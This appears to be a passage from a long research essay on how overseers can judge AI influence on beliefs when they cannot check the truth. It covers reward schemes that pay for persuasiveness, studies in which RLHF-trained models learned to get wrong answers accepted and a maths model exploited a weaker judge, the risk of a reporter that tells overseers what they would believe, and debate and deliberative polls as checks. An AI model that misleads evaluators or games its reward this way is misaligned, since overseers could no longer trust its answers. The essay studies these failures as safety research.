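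These points are about deception in general, but scale makes the conditions for justified interference harder to meet. A defender of paternalism could reply that greater influence also means greater benefits when the AI is right. The defender would still have to show that a chatbot applying one policy of omission to millions of people benefited nearly all of them, although they know different things and would react differently. Jurors can also look up the hidden evidence after the trial, while a person who takes most questions to the same AI may never come across what the AI left out. Simpson also warns that if a state builds a system for controlling information, people who want to abuse it will try to take it over.

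Tarsney takes no position on paternalism between humans, but he opposes it for AI, now and for the foreseeable future. To tell benign paternalism from harmful deception, someone must decide which beliefs the evidence justifies. He argues that paternalism is usually unnecessary where everyone agrees, and that permitting it where people disagree would in effect mean training AI systems to promote the beliefs and values of their developers or regulators. His own standard therefore refers to the beliefs that listeners would endorse if they were well informed. He does accept a "minimal paternalism" that gives people more information by attaching relevant context to what an AI tells them.

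The weak point in this argument is the word "controversial". Doctors may agree that a vaccine is safe while many of their patients doubt it, so paternalism could seem necessary even on questions that experts don't find controversial. A defender could therefore limit an AI to promoting well-established expert opinion. But developers would still decide which opinions are well established, and some of their decisions would be wrong. If the AI withholds evidence for a conclusion that developers wrongly consider false, it removes listeners' best means of discovering the mistake.

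## When the overseer cannot check what is true

An overseer who wants to know whether a vaccine is safe can ask doctors who have studied it. But many of the questions people bring to an AI have no known answer. A patient may want a diagnosis her doctors have been unable to make, or an engineer may want to know whether it is safe to run a huge program that nobody has read in full.

To apply the accuracy criterion, the overseer needs the right answer, or at least a good estimate of what the evidence supports. But people most need an AI's advice on questions they cannot otherwise answer, and those are the questions on which the overseer is least likely to have either.

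This problem arises only when the overseer, like the listener, does not know the answer. The television buyer did not know which sets had 8K resolution, but an overseer with the feature table could still score her beliefs. Overseers will lack the answer more often as AI systems come to know things their developers do not.

### Rewarding what the overseer believes

An overseer who doesn't know whether a claim is true might rely on their own best judgement. Suppose an AI argues for a claim and raises a listener's credence in it from 0.5 to 0.95. The overseer reads the same argument and records the claim as true if they find the argument convincing and as false if they don't. They then reward the AI for any apparent improvement in the squared error of the listener's credence.

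| The claim is | The overseer is | Real improvement | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | convinced | 0.2475 | 0.2475 |
| True | not convinced | 0.2475 | −0.6525 |
| False | convinced | −0.6525 | 0.2475 |
| False | not convinced | −0.6525 | −0.6525 |

The reward depends only on whether the argument convinced the overseer. A persuasive falsehood gets the same reward as a persuasive truth, and the overseer records an improvement in both cases. The AI also loses as much reward for a truth the overseer rejects as for a falsehood the overseer catches, so it learns to avoid truths that are hard to explain.

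With these numbers, the AI gains on average from arguing for a falsehood if it convinces the overseer more than 72.5% of the time. If the AI raises the listener's credence only to 0.6, the threshold falls to 55%.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, training models on a reward designed to imitate human approval barely made them more accurate, but people accepted more of their wrong answers. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program, and the researchers compared these judgements with reliable answers. After training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the reading task, from 46.7% to 70.2% in another, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs.

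In the first version of the reading task, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, which is worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so they were not being careless. One of those programs passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. When the researchers rewarded models for correct answers instead, the models misled people far less often.

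Later work found similar effects. The shop chatbot, for example, learned to make false claims when Liang and colleagues trained it on buyers' satisfaction. AI judges can be fooled too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems, using as the reward the verdicts of a weaker Gemini model that did not see the correct answers. During training, the reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then fell as the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept.

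### Eliciting latent knowledge

Sometimes the AI knows the answer but the overseer does not. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how developers could get the AI to report what it knows.

In one example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery too complicated for people to follow. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people judge the plans by these predictions. A plan might look good only because someone will tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there. To predict that picture, the AI must in some sense have worked out that the tampering will happen. People would be safe if they could ask the AI whether the diamond would still be in the vault and get an honest answer.

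The obvious method is to train a *reporter*, a part of the model that answers questions, on simple cases where people are sure what happened. The trouble is that two very different reporters would do equally well:

- A *direct translator* puts what the AI has worked out into human terms.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

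The two reporters' answers differ only in cases where a person would be fooled, and developers cannot include those cases in the training data because they do not know the right labels. If people mislabel any of the simple cases, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes. If the labels are all correct, the two reporters tie, and Christiano and colleagues think it is not obvious which one training would produce.

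A human simulator would be very hard to catch with the accuracy criterion. It would move the listener towards whatever the overseer would conclude from the visible evidence, so the overseer would record an improvement every time.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves formal versions of this worry. In its example, a model learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. If the engineer makes mistakes that the model can learn to predict, any model that earns the best possible reward in every situation must report what the engineer would believe. Even if every label in training is right, the model may learn to predict the engineer's opinion, and it will then give wrong answers about code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

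The second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that training *may* produce a dishonest model, and it assumes that the training method does not favour honest models over equally successful dishonest ones. Real training might favour honest models. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, point to evidence that neural networks learn simpler rules first, and reporting the truth might be simpler than simulating a person. But they also warn that a simple bad habit, such as agreeing with the user, can be just as easy to learn if evaluators reward it.

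The theorem also covers only methods that reward a model for its behaviour, so developers might do better by examining its internal workings. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models that researchers trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could usually recover the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one.

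Probes have worked less well on models that became misleading without anyone intending it. In the experiments on reading and programming, the researchers tried a probing method that had detected a deliberately planted fault almost perfectly. It did little better than guessing on their own model's wrong programs.

### Training on questions with known answers

Developers can still use questions whose answers they know but hide from the judge. They can measure how often the AI fools the judge, or reward the AI for being truthful and hope that it stays honest on questions nobody can check. They can do the same with simulations in which the designers have chosen the facts.

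There is some evidence that honesty carries over in this way. Liang and colleagues trained chatbots only on shopping conversations and tested them on general benchmarks for truthfulness and invented facts. Chatbots trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome did better than those trained on immediate ratings, which did worse than they had before training.

Other attempts have been less reliable. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that train on easy questions and others that use no answers and look for patterns such as logical consistency. In one test, the prompt for a maths problem mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions. The character was no more likely to be right than wrong, but the mention lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage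 points.

A test on political statements is more worrying for an overseer. The researchers asked whether each statement was factually correct, but almost every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its truth. An overseer who shared that leaning might think the method was working well.

A probe trained only on simple statements about which of two numbers was larger gave one of the better results. With a large Llama model, it ranked a safe sequence of computer commands above a malicious one 87% of the time. With a smaller model, it did so 67% of the time, where chance is 50%. Canavan and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable. They also warn that a failure could go unnoticed in real use, because nobody would have the answers needed to detect it.

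Harris and colleagues try to use unreliable feedback by telling the model how unreliable it is. They trained a small model to say whether a user's answer to an addition problem was right. During training, they often rewarded it for agreeing with wrong answers, but each prompt included a label describing how easily the evaluator could be swayed. They then tested the model with a label it had never seen in training, which described an evaluator who could not be swayed.

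The model accepted 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% after the same training without labels. The 21.6% is an average over nine runs that differed widely, and the model learned to use the label in only six of them. The method also needs accurate labels, and a developer who cannot check the answers may not know how easily the evaluators are fooled.

### Waiting for the answer

An overseer who cannot check a claim today may be able to check it next year. If an AI tells listeners there is a 70% chance of a drought, the overseer can record the listeners' credences and score them against the weather once the season is over. The AI's reward depends on that score, so it gains nothing by persuading the overseer today.

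Liang and colleagues use the same principle when they delay ratings until after a simulated purchase. The model that simulates the result does not use anything the chatbot said. The simulation may be wrong, but the chatbot cannot skew it in its own favor, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort the buyer's expectations.

The result of a decision does not always show whether the advice was good. A patient who has an operation and recovers never learns whether she would have recovered without it. In the simulated shop, showing evaluators only what happened with the chosen product reduced the gap between satisfaction and real value. Showing them the full information reduced it further, but outside a simulation there is usually no way to see what would have happened if someone had chosen differently.

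Detecting a small bias can also take many outcomes. Suppose an AI always tells listeners that events with a 70% chance have an 80% chance. This exaggeration raises the listeners' expected squared error by only 0.01 per question, while luck changes the score by much more. An overseer would need about 340 independent questions to distinguish this AI from one that says 70%, if the difference in average squared error must be at least twice its standard error.

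Sometimes a forecast changes the outcome. If an AI convinces enough customers that a bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. The forecast then gets an excellent score, and rewarding the AI for that score would encourage it to make more such predictions. Overseers can reduce this risk by scoring forecasts of events that listeners cannot affect, such as next month's rainfall.

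A developer training a model now cannot wait thirty years to find out whether its pension advice was good. They could train it on questions that resolve within a month, but would then have to hope that it would also be honest on questions that take decades.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Debate is meant to make the judge's own opinion more reliable. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person or weaker model judges which is right. Each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes. If a long proof has one bad step, the opponent can point to it, and the judge has to check only that step.

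A judge who cannot solve a hard puzzle can often check someone else's solution. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that debate extends what such a judge can verify. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the problem's size, the judge can certify answers to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The paper warns against concluding that people could supervise any AI that solves such problems, because the theory leaves out how AI systems learn.

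In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on scientific topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life. Their experiments had 507 participants. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading an exchange written by Claude Opus 4.5. In the comparison condition, a single AI adviser argued for one statement and the judge could ask it questions.

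| Judge and format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate followed by a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| People, debate followed by a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate moved the human judges from worse than chance, which was 50%, to slightly better, but about four in ten still chose the false statement. The gain on related questions was not statistically significant, so there is little evidence that people learned something they could use elsewhere. Results for AI judges varied by model.

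The single adviser is a weak comparison because it had to defend the false statement half the time, and an honest adviser would not argue for a claim it believed to be false. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes the same feature in earlier studies, where judges were also less accurate with one adviser than with a debate.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) made a fairer comparison by letting the AI systems choose their own positions. One model solved a coding or logic problem and defended its solution. In the debate version, a critic also said whether it agreed with the solution. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct.

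The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairs of models and made no significant difference in the other two. In the three pairs where it helped, it reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. Further rounds of argument produced no measurable improvement, so most of the benefit came from a single independent critique.

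Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the judge took the critic's opinion as evidence in itself and did much less of its own checking. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs. The overseer would also still need questions with known answers to find out whether the critic is better than the judge.

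Kenton and colleagues trained the debaters to win, which these studies did not do. They added a critic to their experiment with the maths solver, rewarding the solver with the share of the judge's votes that accepted its solution and the critic with the rest. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer than without the critic, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when it trained alone. Rewarding the solver for correct answers gave 77.3% accuracy, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

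More usefully, accuracy with the critic stayed close to its peak as training continued. Without the critic, it declined, and a developer who did not have the answers would not have known when to stop training.

The critic could learn to fool the judge too. In early runs with no length limit, it won almost every debate by writing very long critiques. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words, which also prevented it from explaining complicated mistakes properly. They expect debaters will usually learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

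Debate therefore makes a falsehood less likely to convince the judge, but one that does still earns the full reward. The best evidence also comes from maths and code, where a judge can check a critic's claim by redoing a calculation or finding an input that makes the program fail. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether debate would help on questions that nobody can check this way.

### Moral and philosophical questions

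No future event will reveal whether it is wrong to eat animals or whether a person should care as much about strangers as about their family. Developers have no known answers to withhold from a judge, and a critic often cannot point to a step that everyone will recognise as a mistake. Some philosophers think such questions have no true answers, in which case a listener's beliefs about them cannot become more accurate. Even if they have true answers, an overseer has no agreed way to find them.

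A developer who wanted to improve an AI's moral reasoning might ask professional philosophers to grade its arguments. This would reward the AI for whatever philosophers find persuasive. The developer could also penalise the AI whenever a philosopher accepted an argument with a provable error, but this would help only with the small set of arguments where proof is possible. The developer would still be rewarding the AI only for persuasiveness on all other arguments.

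The AI's own confidence may not help much. Canavan and colleagues tested their methods on a mixture of maths solutions and political value judgements, hoping for confident scores on the maths and intermediate ones on the politics. Every method, including some that judged the maths well, gave the political claims roughly as confident scores as the maths. An overseer who relied on these scores could not tell which of the AI's opinions had a firm basis.

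Getting the AI to report what it believes would not solve this problem either. Friedl and colleagues distinguish honesty (saying what one believes) from truthfulness (saying what is true). An AI that wanted the best for everyone and reasoned carefully could still reach a mistaken view about ethics and argue for it sincerely, and it would pass any test for deception.

People might also have good reasons to believe it. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes an assistant that gives correct and useful answers whenever its user can check them. The user comes to trust it on other questions too, and eventually lets it decide which news they read. In the earlier experiment on trust, people who had learned that an AI was reliable were more likely to accept a false answer from it. An AI's accuracy about train times and tax forms is weak evidence that it is right about ethics, but users may not make that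 distinction.

A mistake by a widely trusted AI would also be harder to correct than a mistake by one person. Suppose nine people each have a 20% chance of getting a moral question wrong, and their errors are independent. The majority will be wrong only about 2% of the time. If all nine defer to one AI with the same error rate, the majority will be wrong 20% of the time, and nobody will be left to disagree. This example exaggerates the protection that disagreement provides, because people learn from the same culture and their moral errors are far from independent. But an AI that persuaded everyone would remove whatever protection disagreement does provide.

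The error could then spread to later AI systems. If developers train the next model on human judgements that the previous model has shaped, training will reward the new model for repeating the mistake. Agreement between successive models would then look like evidence that the mistaken belief is true.

Applied strictly, the accuracy criterion would prevent this by forbidding any influence on moral beliefs, because nobody can show that the influence makes them more accurate. But it would also stop an AI from pointing out that someone's principles contradict each other, or from offering an argument they asked to hear. This is a serious objection to requiring demonstrated accuracy for legitimate influence. Suspending the criterion whenever the truth is unknown would be no better, because the AI would then be free to persuade people where its mistakes are hardest to detect.

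The overseer can still apply the rule to the parts of a moral argument that have answers. If someone is deciding whether to eat fish, the overseer can check what the AI says about whether fish feel pain and whether its conclusion follows from its premises. But to judge the AI's influence on how much a fish's pain should count, the overseer needs a standard other than the truth, such as what that person would conclude after hearing all sides and having time to think.

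## The listener's own informed judgement as a substitute for the truth

Tarsney proposes that a statement is deceptive on some question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those she would endorse under *semi-ideal conditions*. Under these conditions, she must have seen all the relevant information available to humanity as a whole, such as anything on the public internet, and had enough time to think, given how hard the question is.

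Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether a planned bypass would reduce traffic in her town. Her credence that it would is 0.3. If she read all the public evidence and thought it over, she would endorse a credence of 0.6.

| Her credence | Distance from 0.6 | Is the message deceptive? | Squared error if the bypass would work | Squared error if it would not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (before) | 0.30 | | 0.49 | 0.09 |
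| 0.50 | 0.10 | no | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | yes | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.35 | yes | 0.0025 | 0.90 |

A message that moves her to 0.5 brings her closer to 0.6, so it is not deceptive. One that moves her to 0.2 takes her further away, and one that moves her to 0.95 overshoots 0.6 by so much that she also ends up further away than she began. If distance is the absolute difference between the probabilities, the limit for overshooting is 0.9. Tarsney suggests Kullback–Leibler divergence as a more general measure, which would lower the limit to about 0.85.

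An overseer who knew the truth and applied the accuracy criterion would reach different verdicts. The criterion permits moving the listener to 0.5 or 0.95 if the bypass would work, but only to 0.2 if it would not. Tarsney's verdicts are the same in both cases, so the overseer does not need to know whether the bypass would work. His test is in effect the expected-accuracy test, except that *q* is the credence the listener herself would endorse instead of the overseer's estimate of what the evidence supports.

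Tarsney defines manipulation similarly, but in terms of choices. A statement is manipulative if it tends to make the listener choose an option that, under semi-ideal conditions, she would consider worse than the one she would otherwise have chosen. This definition gives a sensible result for Krueger's slot machines, provided the payoffs are public. The speaker's report on Blue is not deceptive about what Blue pays, but it is manipulative, because a listener who knew both payoffs would rather play Blue.

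### Why the conditions are only semi-ideal

Under Tarsney's conditions, the listener sees only public information, has limited time, and may reason badly or draw the wrong conclusions from what she sees. He chose these conditions rather than perfect rationality so that researchers could put people in them, or something close to them, and find out what they believe. Nobody can observe what a person would believe if she were perfectly rational, so an overseer who used that standard would have to guess, and would probably guess something close to their own opinion.

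He avoids using the truth as the standard mainly because of the same worry, which also led him to oppose paternalism by AI. He also requires the definition to cover statements that mislead without being false, such as a news channel's constant reports of crimes by members of one group, and to apply to an AI whether or not it has beliefs or intentions.

Tarsney considers a simpler safeguard, which Owain Evans and others proposed in 2021. If an AI never says anything it should have known was false, users can ask it whether a day of their own research would greatly change their minds. Tarsney thinks this is useful but not enough, because people who read an advertisement cannot ask it questions, and a capable AI might discourage a user from asking the right ones.

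### The hard cases again

The smoker whom a chatbot frightened into believing that smoking causes lung cancer would endorse that belief after reading the research. By Tarsney's definitions, the conversation is therefore not deceptive, and it is not manipulative either if she would also endorse quitting. He seems willing to accept such results. He says that Kenton and colleagues focus on process while he focuses on outcomes, and he thinks an AI may rely on intuitions and mental shortcuts if people end up with beliefs they would endorse on informed reflection. His test is still an outcome standard, but its target is the listener's own informed judgement instead of the truth.

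Tarsney does not ask whether the smoker would, after reflection, endorse the *way* the chatbot persuaded her, but an overseer could add that question. She might accept one honest picture of a diseased lung but object to nightly reminders of her funeral. This would be a process standard, but the smoker rather than the overseer would decide which emotional appeals were fitting.

True beliefs held on bad grounds pass the test for the same reason. The man who believes in the Moon landings because of their huge television audience would be even more confident if he read about the reflectors, so the television argument moves him closer to the belief he would endorse. This verdict might change because by "endorse" Tarsney means endorse as appropriate in the person's actual circumstances. If those circumstances include the evidence the man has actually heard, his better-informed self might say that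 a large audience does not justify a credence of 0.95. But Tarsney expects that the endorsed belief will usually be the one the person would form under semi-ideal conditions, and on that reading the man's reasons make no difference.

When the chatbot hid the vaccine's side effects, the woman's credence that she is safer vaccinated rose from 0.7 to 0.95. Suppose the full facts would alarm her at first, but she would settle at 0.9 after careful thought. The omission then brings her closer to the belief she would endorse, so it is not deceptive under Tarsney's definition. If she would settle at 0.4 instead, the omission increases her distance from that belief from 0.3 to 0.55 and is deceptive. Tarsney uses hidden side effects to argue against standards based on the truth, but under his own definition the omission is deceptive only if she would still be alarmed after careful thought. Denying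 the side effects outright is deceptive in both cases, because the public evidence would convince her that they are possible.

Private facts cause another problem. A patient's cancer test result is not available to humanity as a whole. A healthy-looking woman who had read everything public but had not seen her result would put her chance of cancer at 1%. Read literally, the definition makes it deceptive to tell her truthfully that she tested positive, because the news moves her estimate to 9.2%. The obvious fix is to add whatever the speaker knows to the information she would have seen.

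### A listener who would stay wrong

The most serious difficulty is that some people would still be mistaken after seeing all the evidence. Suppose a man's credence in the Moon landings is 0.5, but after a month of reading everything on the subject he would settle on 0.2, because he would find the hoax websites convincing. Under this standard, a chatbot deceives him if it raises his credence to 0.8 by telling him about the reflectors left on the Moon, but not if it lowers his credence to 0.25 by repeating the hoax arguments.

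There is some evidence that looking into a question can make people less accurate. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, asked Americans to judge recent news articles and compared their answers with those of professional fact-checkers. In the first of five experiments, people encouraged to search online were 19% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. In the second, people judged an article both before and after searching. Of those who had correctly rejected a false or misleading article, 17.6% changed their answer to "true" after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly accepted one changed their answer the other way.

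The effect was about as large when new participants judged the same articles three to six months later, when fact-checkers had had more time to respond. It was concentrated among people whose searches returned unreliable sources. Aslett and colleagues suggest that publishers of false stories often copy one another, so a search can turn up several sites that appear to confirm the story.

These experiments show that approximating semi-ideal conditions with a quick search could set the wrong standard. They do not show that people would stay wrong if they read everything and took their time, since a quick search is far from semi-ideal conditions. AI could make the problem worse. Tarsney warns that language models can produce enormous numbers of reviews, articles and essays, and these would become part of the public information his definition relies on.

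On a question like the Moon landings, an overseer has much better grounds for a view than this man does, and it is hard to see why his mistaken view should be the standard. Tarsney would presumably answer that someone must decide which questions are settled, and that he does not want developers to do it. That answer is more convincing for the bypass, or for a question about taxes or abortion, than for the Moon landings.

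### Deception and honest mistakes

The philosopher Tom-Felix Berger makes a different objection in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (2026). Berger argues that definitions based only on behaviour miss what is distinctive about *strategic* deception, because they do not reliably distinguish it from error. A longer draft, under the name Thormann, gives the example of Mary, whose phone shows the wrong date. She tells John that today is Tuesday and shows him the phone. John now has a false belief that he would have rejected if he had seen the correct date, so Mary's statement meets Tarsney's definition, even though she has made a mistake and has not deceived him.

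The same can happen with a language model. Suppose there is no seahorse emoji, but people on several internet forums say there is one, and a model has learned this from them. When a user asks, the model tells the user that the emoji exists and links to a forum. The answer is deceptive by Tarsney's definition even though it matches the model's internal representation of the facts.

Berger's alternative attributes simplified beliefs and desires to AI systems. These are internal states that together guide behaviour, so that if the belief-like state is correct, the behaviour tends to bring about what the desire-like state represents. Even a thermostat has them in a very limited form, because it compares the measured temperature with the set one. An AI strategically deceives a person if it causes a false belief that it represents as false, and does so because it "wants" the person to hold that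 belief and "expects" its behaviour to have this effect. The model that is wrong about the emoji does not meet this definition.

The draft acknowledges that Tarsney was defining deceptive statements rather than strategic deception, so the two definitions can coexist. Tarsney's is more useful for judging an answer's effect, since the user is wrong about the emoji whatever caused the error, while Berger's is more useful for deciding how to respond to the error. A developer can correct a model's mistake with better data, but a model that adapts falsehoods to what each listener will believe is more dangerous and may behave perfectly during tests. The draft concludes that researchers should look for deception in a model's internal states, though it is not yet clear whether current models have the states that Berger's definition requires.

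Berger's definition requires the listener's belief to be *false*, so it cannot replace Tarsney's on questions whose answers nobody can check. An overseer who does not know whether the bypass would work cannot apply Berger's definition.

### Measuring what people would endorse

Tarsney describes how evaluators could test an AI directly. They would record people's beliefs before and after they read its output, and compare both with what people endorse under conditions as close to semi-ideal as the evaluators can arrange. They would repeat this for many people and many questions. Developers could then train models to mislead less, and regulators could ban the worst ones.

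Tarsney calls this "not remotely realistic to do at scale". Testing a single model would take thousands of hours of human work, and developers can easily produce many variants of each one. He therefore suggests training a *defensive system*, an AI that flags misleading statements from other AIs and adds context. Developers would need the expensive human data only about once per generation of AI. Unlike a participant in a debate between AIs, the defensive system would not argue for a side on a fixed question and might reply only once. He also proposes that AI-generated content should come with a record of the model, the prompt and the unedited output, so that a defensive system could check whether someone had asked for a misleading text.

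He expects defensive systems to have an advantage, because it should be easier to lead people towards beliefs they would endorse than away from them. Experiments by Costello and colleagues give this mixed support. GPT-4o was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them, but a second chatbot that rebutted its false claims more than reversed the increase in conspiracy belief.

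### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

Social scientists have already collected some of the expensive human data for other purposes. In a *deliberative poll*, a method that James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, organisers survey a random sample of citizens about policy proposals. The participants then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another, before answering the same questions again. They do not see all the available information, but they get much more of it, and more time to think, than most people do before answering a survey.

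*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used four of these polls, held in the United States between 2019 and 2023, to judge the influence of chatbots. Its 65 proposals include giving every adult $1,000 a month, taxing the wealth of the richest Americans and training chatbots to offer friendship but not romance.

These proposals have no agreed right answer. Evidence can show how much a wealth tax would raise, but people who agree about the revenue may still disagree about whether the tax is fair. The accuracy criterion therefore cannot be used to judge a move from 4 to 6 on a scale of support. People can accept deliberative polls as the standard without agreeing on which way opinion should move, as long as they agree that the polls are a fair way to change it.

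In the experiment, 4,088 Americans rated proposals from 0 to 10, talked to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and rated the proposals again. Three-quarters discussed the policy topic and the rest discussed travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who had them said they had changed their views.

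Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the policy conversations. This association was statistically significant for proposals about both American politics (p = 0.02) and AI chatbots (p = 0.01). It was not significant among people who had talked about travel. The *p*-values suggest that the match is unlikely to be chance, but they don't measure how close it is.

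The six models had very similar effects on people's opinions, although participants rated some much more highly than others. They found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower on most of these qualities. How much people liked a conversation was therefore a poor guide to how it changed their opinions.

### The same average with a wider spread

Participants' opinions became more alike in the polls, where the standard deviation of their ratings fell by 0.13. After the chatbot conversations, their opinions became more varied, and the standard deviation rose by 0.11 for the political proposals and 0.10 for the proposals about chatbots. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and barely changed after the conversations.

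For example, one person might rate a proposal 4 and another might rate it 6. A deliberative poll might move them to 5.5 and 6.5, while a chatbot moves them to 3 and 9. Both raise the average from 5 to 6, but the chatbot lowers the first person's rating when deliberation would have raised it. By Tarsney's definition the chatbot misled her, and comparing the averages would not reveal this.

Hewitt and colleagues checked for part of this problem by comparing people of the same party or with similar starting opinions, and the association with the polls remained. They suggest the chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this. Discussing policy may not have caused the wider spread, because the difference from the group that discussed travel was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

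Another possible explanation is that the participants had nobody else to talk to. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people prepared for a group discussion in one of three ways. The discussion brought each group's most extreme opinions closer together in all three cases, and did so most for people who had prepared with an AI that helped them reflect. This suggests that talking to other people may narrow disagreement in a way that a private conversation with a chatbot does not.

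### Why it should not be a training target

In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt say that developers should not train models to match the polls or aim for a perfect correlation with them. A different random sample of citizens might have changed their minds differently, and a model might move people in the "right" direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. A model could also do better than a poll, for example by giving people relevant facts that the briefing materials left out.

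Training would make the second problem worse. If support for a wealth tax had risen in a poll, a chatbot could earn its reward by raising support in any way that worked, including by frightening people. A method meant to keep developers from choosing people's political opinions would then reward an AI for pushing everyone towards the average opinion of a few hundred people.

Kroner Dale and colleagues want to use the comparison as a warning sign instead. If a new model's influence didn't correlate with the polls, or correlated negatively, someone should investigate. They would be especially concerned about a difference that benefited the model's developer. They also recommend other tests, such as whether the model makes people more likely to believe true information.

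The method has limits even as an alarm. Experts choose what goes into the briefing materials, and no choice is completely neutral. All the data come from the United States, and the idea that deliberation makes a change of opinion legitimate belongs to a liberal democratic tradition that not everyone shares. Polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll on it.

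### Simulated listeners

Cost also remains a problem, since each new model needs a new experiment with human participants. Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to use simulated users for routine checks and to recruit people only when a simulation gives an unusual result. Two attempts to simulate deliberative polls suggest that this will be difficult.

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, had five models play participants in the 2019 poll America in One Room. The models answered questions before and after reading balanced information. On questions about the opposing party, the real participants became slightly less hostile, by 0.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while GPT-5.1's characters became more hostile, by 0.50 points. Three other models' characters became less hostile, but by five to seven times as much as the real participants, and the fifth model's hardly changed. The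 comparison is not exact, because the real participants had also talked to one another. GPT-5.1 did better on policy questions, but its characters still moved in the opposite direction from the real participants on 12 of 47.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) based simulated citizens on the survey records of 498 real people from a 2017 South Korean poll about two nuclear reactors. The simulated citizens did not reproduce the real participants' initial opinions or how those opinions changed. In separate simulated debates on other policy questions, between 35% and 50% of the characters changed sides. But for five of the six models, the groups ended with nearly the same balance of opinion whether or not the characters could see one another's arguments.

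These studies tested whether models can imitate people in a deliberative poll, while Kroner Dale and colleagues need to predict how people respond to a chatbot. They intend to check their simulation against experiments with real people, and may find that it works better. The simulation would have to be good at detecting harmful influence, because a model that misled real people but not simulated ones would never trigger the human experiment.
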